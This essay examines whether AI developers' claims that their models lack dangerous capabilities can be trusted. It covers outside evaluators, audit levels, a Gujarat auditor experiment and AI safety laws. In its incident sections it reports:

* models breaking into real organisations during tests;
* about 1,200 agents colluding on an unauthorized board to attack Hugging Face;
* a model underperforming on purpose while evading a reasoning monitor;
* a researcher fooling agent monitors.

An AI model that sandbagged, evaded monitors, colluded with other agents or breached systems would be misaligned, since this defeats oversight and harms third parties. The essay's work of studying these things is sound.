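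A setting meant for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

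That conclusion is plausible, but the search could have missed an attacker working as a red-teamer. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have gotten a red-teaming job with a vendor, and such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 conversations where that person would most likely have been. If none of the 30 was malicious, the 95% upper bound on the malicious share is 9.5%, or about 36 of the 378. The red-teaming conversations are a rough positive control, since they show that the search could detect harmful requests, but Anthropic would need to know how many such requests the search missed to estimate its sensitivity.

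Anthropic's February risk report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic raised that past rating to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems. One other had already been reported in April 2026, when an outsider warned Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access for about two weeks without the biological classifiers.

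These were failures of safeguards and do not show that Anthropic had misjudged what its models could do. It had already said that the models might be dangerous without safeguards, and for some users there were none.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure on 30 July 2026. During badly configured hacking tests, some as early as April, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic did not notice the intrusions at the time and found them in a review of old tests that it began after an incident at OpenAI.

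Anthropic probably searched 141,006 test runs in this review. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives who had questioned Anthropic about the incidents, refers to "the 141,006 runs you reviewed". Zvi instead writes that the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, but the letter is the better guide because it responds to Anthropic's own answers. Three incidents would then be about one in 47,000 runs. This rate is not reliable, because Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, kinds of test and period the runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there had been no other incidents. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

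The delay in detection matters more for the reliability of declarations than the rate of intrusions. Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had detected none of the three intrusions, although the evidence was in the company's records. If someone had asked in June whether its models had ever attacked a real organisation during testing, Anthropic could sincerely have said it knew of no such case.

The incidents also affected Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025, and the company still called it very low in February 2026. In August Anthropic raised the rating to low, writing that its arguments probably still supported the old rating but that the incidents had made it less certain. The Next Web reports that senior staff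 disagreed about the change, citing a review of the draft that Anthropic commissioned from its own model, Mythos 5, and published. According to the same review, Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment.

A larger incident occurred at OpenAI between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them.

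The nearest published declaration is for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released the same month and rated High for hacking. In OpenAI's policy, High includes the ability to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. If the agents were of that generation, OpenAI had already said its models might be capable of such an attack. The attack would count against OpenAI's other claim, that GPT-5.6 was below Critical, only if Hugging Face's systems were hardened to the standard that the Critical level describes, or if the method was new. Even then, it would be hard to draw conclusions about a single model, because several hundred agents sharing their findings can do things that one agent in a test cannot.

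The failures at OpenAI were in the agents' isolation and conduct. A capability threshold covers neither, so the rating could be accurate and still leave readers unprepared for the attack. OpenAI then imposed strict controls on training and evaluation, and soon concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

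None of these disclosures is a confirmed case of a developer missing a dangerous capability. They don't show that such errors are rare, because a capability that nobody has used leaves no victims or logs, as a breach does. They do show how well the companies knew what was happening on their own systems. In the August report, Anthropic also describes training mistakes that it found again after believing it had fixed them. For example, misconfigured filters had failed to remove a set of transcripts of AI deception from the training data for several generations of models. A company that overlooks a disabled filter for eleven months may also overlook a fault in a capability test, which is harder to notice.

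### Whether the declarations have lost their content

A sceptical reader could conclude that declarations now tell outsiders less than they used to. Anthropic treats every recent leading model as having reached CB-1, so that statement no longer distinguishes one model from another. It kept its negative declaration on novel weapons despite a finding of significant uplift, because the threshold had changed. All three companies have moved from fixed scores towards overall judgement, and METR found the published case for one such judgement inadequate. thezvi thinks that an overall assessment works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if it does not. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has such a culture.

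Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all now conceded that a dangerous capability is present or may be. A developer that denied danger whatever its tests showed would never concede this, so none of the three followed that rule without exception. This means their earlier reports that no dangerous capability was found must have carried some information. How much depends on how late the concessions came, and the record is not enough to determine that.

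One reason for doubt is that developers may concede a capability only when doing so has little consequence for them. When Anthropic announced that it could not rule out dangerous help from Opus 4, it also announced the safeguards that allowed it to release the model. A company that kept denying a capability until its safeguards were ready would leave the same record. The other three companies made their concessions within the next three months. They may have reached similar levels of capability at about the same time, or they may have found it easier to admit the danger once a rival had done so and still released its model.

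OpenAI's recent ratings are harder to explain in this way. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new safeguards because of a possible Critical rating. The pause was costly, although a reputation for having the strongest hacking model may also have commercial value. On the same day in November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI research and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. A company that issued the same reassurance, or the same precaution, for every model would not have rated them differently.

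The remaining negative findings on novel biological weapons deserve the least weight. Anthropic changed the threshold, OpenAI changed most of the tests, and both companies concede that their models are dangerous at the level below. According to Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 card, scores fell slightly from the previous generation on the High-level biology tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level tests, while GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. He doubts that the models belong at the Critical level for biology, but is not confident.

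OpenAI had already tested whether it would notice if a model underperformed on purpose. It told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not report that Astra does this without being told to, but concluded that if Astra did try to underperform covertly, OpenAI probably could not catch it reliably.

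## Evaluators and auditors from outside the company

OpenAI itself found that it probably couldn't catch Astra underperforming on purpose, and it chose to publish that finding. Readers who don't want to rely on a developer's candour need someone outside the company to check too.

An outside evaluator can run tests that the developer did not design, so it is less likely to repeat the developer's mistakes. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one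 from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities.

An evaluator with access to non-public evidence can also check what a developer left out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft report with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages would have changed a reader's mind.

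Finally, an evaluator's agreement is more informative when the evaluator is free to disagree in public. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of negative declarations are false, and that an evaluator would object to 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. If the evaluator endorses a declaration, the probability that it is false falls to about 5%. If the developer can stop the evaluator from publishing, an endorsement is just as informative, but readers never see the objections. A right to edit does more damage, because if the developer can turn half of the objections into endorsements, the probability that an endorsed declaration is false rises to about 14%.

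The terms of METR's work vary widely between projects. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw written reasoning, but METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing. Anthropic had a similar chance to edit the summary of METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and that evaluation was not meant to verify the company's thresholds. METR has also tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, because anyone can download them. The companies could not edit or block those results, but METR had no internal evidence to compare them with.

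### The terms of METR's pilot

METR negotiated more freedom for a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI and how quickly the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

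METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Earlier projects had needed more caveats, and METR attributes this firmer conclusion to wider analysis and deeper access. Access to internal models matters because a company may use a model for months before it publishes a system card, or may never release the model. Reading a model's raw reasoning gives evaluators another, imperfect way to notice when it recognizes that it is being tested.

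None of the four companies could veto the public report, which makes its favourable finding more credible than one that a company had to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. But METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account, and describes several concessions.

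Until a company approved the release of its information, it could read METR's private report on it, dislike the findings and withdraw without the public being told. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. The favourable finding still applies to the four, but it is little evidence about the rest of the industry. The option to leave may also have given the companies some influence over the wording, since METR would have lost part of its evidence if one had withdrawn.

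The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. This promise gives readers some assurance that undisclosed redactions don't hide anything serious. They can rely on the main conclusion as far as they trust METR's judgement, but they can't check the evidence that led to it. METR says that companies removed a number of interesting details that didn't meet its threshold for telling readers.

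METR also made concessions to protect its working relations with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. The absence of criticism of any one company is therefore weak evidence in that company's favor. METR stands by its main conclusions, which these concessions affect less because they concerned matters it thought peripheral.

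The pilot does not cover biological weapons, so checking whether Anthropic was right about CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, would require a different evaluator.

### A disagreement over the pace of research

METR's next large project did test a negative declaration. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was less confident in the private version that METR saw. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

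"Less than two" was true, but it would be true of both 1.1 and 1.97, and readers of the public version could not tell which was closer to the actual figure. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

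According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR made its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR's staff did not all agree, and they remained uncertain.

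Anthropic may still have been right in September, when it reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Other causes may explain part of the acceleration, and "sustained" can be interpreted in different ways. But someone who read only the Opus 5.5 system card would not have guessed that the company might be so close to the threshold.

METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether findings depended on it. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers notice what is missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent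 team might have read it differently.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

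In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity in September, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish more. She concedes that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and a developer can hire the friendly one. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" developers' claims is the right goal yet, because most of the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She would rather evaluators investigate the risks themselves and publish what they find.

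McCandlish's argument applies to a few details about how to build better models. It isn't a reason for a developer to withhold the size of an estimate, and in this case the number was more informative than the sentence Anthropic published.

### How much assurance an audit can give

In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It should cover the whole company, including the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions.

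At AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time, typically weeks, on particular AI systems and rely heavily on what the company gives them. If the developer hands over everything relevant, they could establish that it reported its tests accurately and that its published conclusion follows from the results. The best current evaluations are roughly at this level, but METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 did not reach it for Anthropic's thresholds.

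AAL-2 involves months of work and wider access to documents, systems and staff. Auditors could find out which tests the developer ran but didn't publish, whether staff disagreed about the conclusion, and whether a more capable model was already in use inside the company. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic was a step towards this level, though it covered only one risk.

At AAL-3, auditors keep their access for longer and depend less on the company's account. They could compare what staff tell them with records they collect themselves, so a developer would find it hard to hide a bad result. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors. Governments would need this standard to rely on negative declarations in a treaty.

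The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels need technical tools that don't exist yet. Even an AAL-4 audit could confirm only that a developer ran its tests properly and reported them honestly. Both the developer and its auditors will miss a dangerous capability that nobody knows how to bring out.

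### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for their clients

The four levels describe what auditors can see, but auditors may not report all of it. The best experimental evidence on whether they do comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where highly polluting factories must have an outside firm audit their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid these firms. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms".

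The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half to stay in the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, independent technicians measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

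The old system was badly corrupted, and auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, but the technicians' measurements put the share at 59%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught only 7 of every 59 factories over the limit, or about 12%. At least 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report (about 56%) were therefore over the limit, compared with 59% of all factories, so a clean report was almost uninformative.

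Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as complying with the limit fell by about 80%, from about 29% to about 6%. Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so they had known how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it honestly.

The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and those that had been polluting most made the largest cuts. Honest reports mattered because the regulator could act on them, and it was most likely to punish extreme violations.

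The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A technician can return to the same chimney and measure its emissions, whereas METR and Anthropic could study the same data and still be unsure what it meant. An auditor of AI who wanted to please a client could therefore do so more easily without writing anything false.

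### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

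Anthropic started with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

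These terms improve on the pilot's, since METR no longer has to decide whether a redaction is important enough to mention. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the second tier can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. But SecureBio, which has been reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. That chapter contains the finding that Anthropic's models remain below CB-2, which is the company's negative declaration that most needs an outside opinion. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

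OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get access for particular projects rather than the access an employee has. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

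OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. None of the projects that Mowshowitz describes would check whether OpenAI's models are below the Critical threshold for biology. If Apollo reports in 2027 that it found nothing wrong, that will be weak evidence that the declarations in OpenAI's system cards are correct.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. That would give readers some reason to suspect bad news, although OpenAI might also refuse because an employee was mistaken.

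Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC article, reports that two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators may miss what those employees know, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

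METR's position at Anthropic is better in one respect than that of the old auditors in the Gujarat experiment, because METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies it evaluates. But the companies give it free use of their models, and it needs their permission to see anything that isn't public. Losing access to a leading developer would make an evaluator much less useful to donors and the public. Access can therefore influence an evaluator as fees influence an auditor, and METR's own account of its restraint in the pilot suggests that access did influence it.

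*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is more critical, arguing that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to disqualify itself under the rules that apply to accountants. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

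METR's record is the best answer to this criticism. In May, METR (2026) publicly found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it questioned whether the company was still below its early-warning threshold. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that November, so the criticism could have been especially unwelcome. An evaluator that only wanted to please its client would not have published either criticism. But this record depends on the character of a few people at METR, and Anthropic's other evaluators may behave differently under the same incentives.

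### Audit laws and the White House accord

A law could take some of these choices away from developers. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires independent audits of large developers. This stops a company from ending outside scrutiny altogether, but if the company still hires the auditor, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories could. American law also requires audits of company accounts, and audit partners still had reason to avoid adverse opinions.

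California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. They could have chosen which approved body to use, so the bodies would have had a reason to compete by being lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that was too lenient, but would first have had to discover that its certificates were unreliable. In the Gujarat experiment, remeasuring a sample of factories solved this problem.

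California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not change who selects or pays the auditors. Its main benefit would be a public record of complaints, which could make an auditor's reputation matter to people other than the client.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and less demanding. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in it to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling this commitment, but it could have said the same of agreements with much weaker terms.

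The AI Security Institute, a British government body that designs its own tests, is the closest example of an evaluator that doesn't depend on developers or donors for money. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how well successive models perform on hacking tasks at four skill levels, from technical non-expert to expert. It also covers skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers or to speed up AI research. Outsiders can use these trends to estimate how likely a new model is to be dangerous before they read the developer's findings. But developers give the institute early access to models voluntarily, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies has reason to stay on good terms with them.

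| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | The organisers, but not the factory |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Either side |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI | No common rule | Either side, within the contract |
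| California SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer can switch; the state can withdraw approval |
| White House accord | The developer | Left open | The developer |
| AI Security Institute | The British government, with the developer's consent | British taxpayers | Either side |

No AI arrangement in the table has all the features of the experiment in Gujarat. METR and the British institute come closest on payment, but a developer can end its cooperation with either. None of the arrangements includes a second team that routinely repeats a random sample of the first team's work.

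### Cost, security and the shortage of auditors

Outside evaluation is expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to do it. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A company preparing one of the largest share sales in history can afford such sums, but a small developer might not be able to. Regulators could therefore require deeper audits only for the most capable models, as the proposal for assurance levels recommends.

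Who pays an evaluator matters more than how much the evaluator is paid. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. The factories in Gujarat could have paid into the central fund without choosing who received the money, and AI developers could do the same through a levy. Accenture depends on Anthropic much less than a small charity would, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers' confidence that AI is safe.

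Developers reasonably worry that evaluators will leak their secrets or lose them to hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses.

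Evaluators can limit how much confidential information could be stolen from them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices and on its computers, as METR's now do at Anthropic, also don't need to take much information away, but the developer may be able to watch what they look at. Strict secrecy can also make an evaluation worse, because it makes it harder for evaluators to ask colleagues for a second opinion.

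The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents Anthropic produces, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He would still rather have six people than none. *The situation we are in*, by haggstrom, quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations are "woefully under-resourced" for the number of evaluations that companies and governments want from them.

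More money should help, though it takes time to train people who understand both AI and, say, virology, and developers can pay them more than a charity can. Evaluators could also use their existing staff differently. The technicians in Gujarat rechecked a random sample of chimneys, and because auditors didn't know which readings would be checked, they had a reason to get all of them right. Similarly, after a developer has committed to its results, a small team could choose a few of the tests behind each negative declaration at random and rerun them from the beginning. Six people could do that for several models a year, and it would give outsiders their first estimate of how often developers' own results are wrong.

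## Legal duties, penalties and protected disclosure

An outside evaluator may discover that a developer's report was false, but the discovery will deter other false reports only if the developer is harmed by it. A legal penalty would do that harm. It also gives outsiders some reason to believe a statement they can't check, because a developer that knowingly made a false statement would risk being penalized.

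### When lying stops paying

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model is dangerous. It can admit this and spend three months building stronger safeguards, or it can publish a false negative declaration and release the model now. Let *G* be what it gains by releasing now, *F* the penalty for a false statement, and *q* the probability that an authority discovers the falsehood and proves it. A developer that cares only about money will tell the truth if:

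***q* × *F* > *G***

Suppose the early release is worth $200 million and the penalty is 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If *q*, the chance of being caught, is 50%, the expected penalty is $300 million and the developer does better by telling the truth. If *q* is 10%, the expected penalty falls to $60 million, so the developer does better by lying, even though the fine is three times the gain. The developer breaks even when *q* is one in three.

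A higher fine can't make up for very poor detection. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, the company's entire revenue for the year, to deter the company. A very low fine wouldn't deter a developer even if it were certain to be caught. With a maximum of $1 million, the developer would still gain $199 million overall.

The formula leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would add to *F*, and managers who wouldn't lie for any amount of money. It also applies only to a developer that knows its statement is false. In the earlier example, the developer reported half of its positive results as negative. A penalty that stopped this would lower the chance that a model declared safe is dangerous from 13% to 3%. But no fine for false statements would improve a weak test that the developer reports honestly.

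### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives the full text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

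In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties and the penalties. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on capability tests | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Same as California | A report with test results and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable |
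| Recipient | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Timing | At or before each release of a new or substantially modified model | Same as California | At release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Models used only inside the company | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Confidential summaries to a state financial regulator, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Generally not covered |
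| Prohibited statements | Materially false or misleading ones, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Same as California | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an official request, if intentional or negligent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Left to the developer | Thresholds, tests and how to interpret results | Same as California | The level of acceptable risk, and the choice of tests within the Code's standards |

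The two state laws give developers the most freedom in setting thresholds, which is where a negative declaration is most vulnerable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The developer writes a safety framework with its own thresholds and must then follow it. It can change the framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore narrow a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, and truthfully report that its model was below the new one.

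Requiring developers to keep their own promises also favours those that promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks between 8% and 34%, and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. It adds that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of SB 53. Anthropic's framework scored highest, so it probably contains the most commitments that prosecutors could check.

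SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition doesn't include automated AI research, so the ban might not apply to a developer that lied about its model's ability to do such research, although a separate ban covers false statements about following its own framework.

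The exception for honest mistakes applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. A company that relied on a test it had already called saturated might have trouble showing that its conclusion was reasonable. But a court would probably look to normal industry practice when deciding this, which a few large developers largely determine.

The European rule is broader because it covers incomplete information. A developer that sends the Commission five of its 20 biology results when asked for all of them could be fined even if those five are accurate. The Code also asks developers to describe foreseeable conditions under which their argument for acceptable risk would no longer hold, which is similar to STREAM's falsification criterion. However, the full answer goes to the AI Office, so the public still has to trust officials to read it critically.

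Outsiders learn least about models that a company uses but hasn't released. While drafting SB 53, California's legislature removed the assessments of these models from public disclosure, and the state's public records act doesn't apply to the summaries that officials receive. The law does require a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction and to keep the original text for five years. This preserves the redacted text for investigators, but not the results of any test the developer left out of the document.

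Both states reduced their penalties before the laws took effect. California's maximum had been $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the example above, a $30 million fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine could deter the developer if the Commission had at least a one in three chance of proving the falsehood.

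### Allegations and investigations so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking, and its framework requires safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI disputes the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

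OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

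OpenAI's defence rests on its statement that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, which it said its experts had confirmed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there has been no finding on the allegation, which OpenAI denies. Unclear wording in the framework could make a violation harder to prove, because a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

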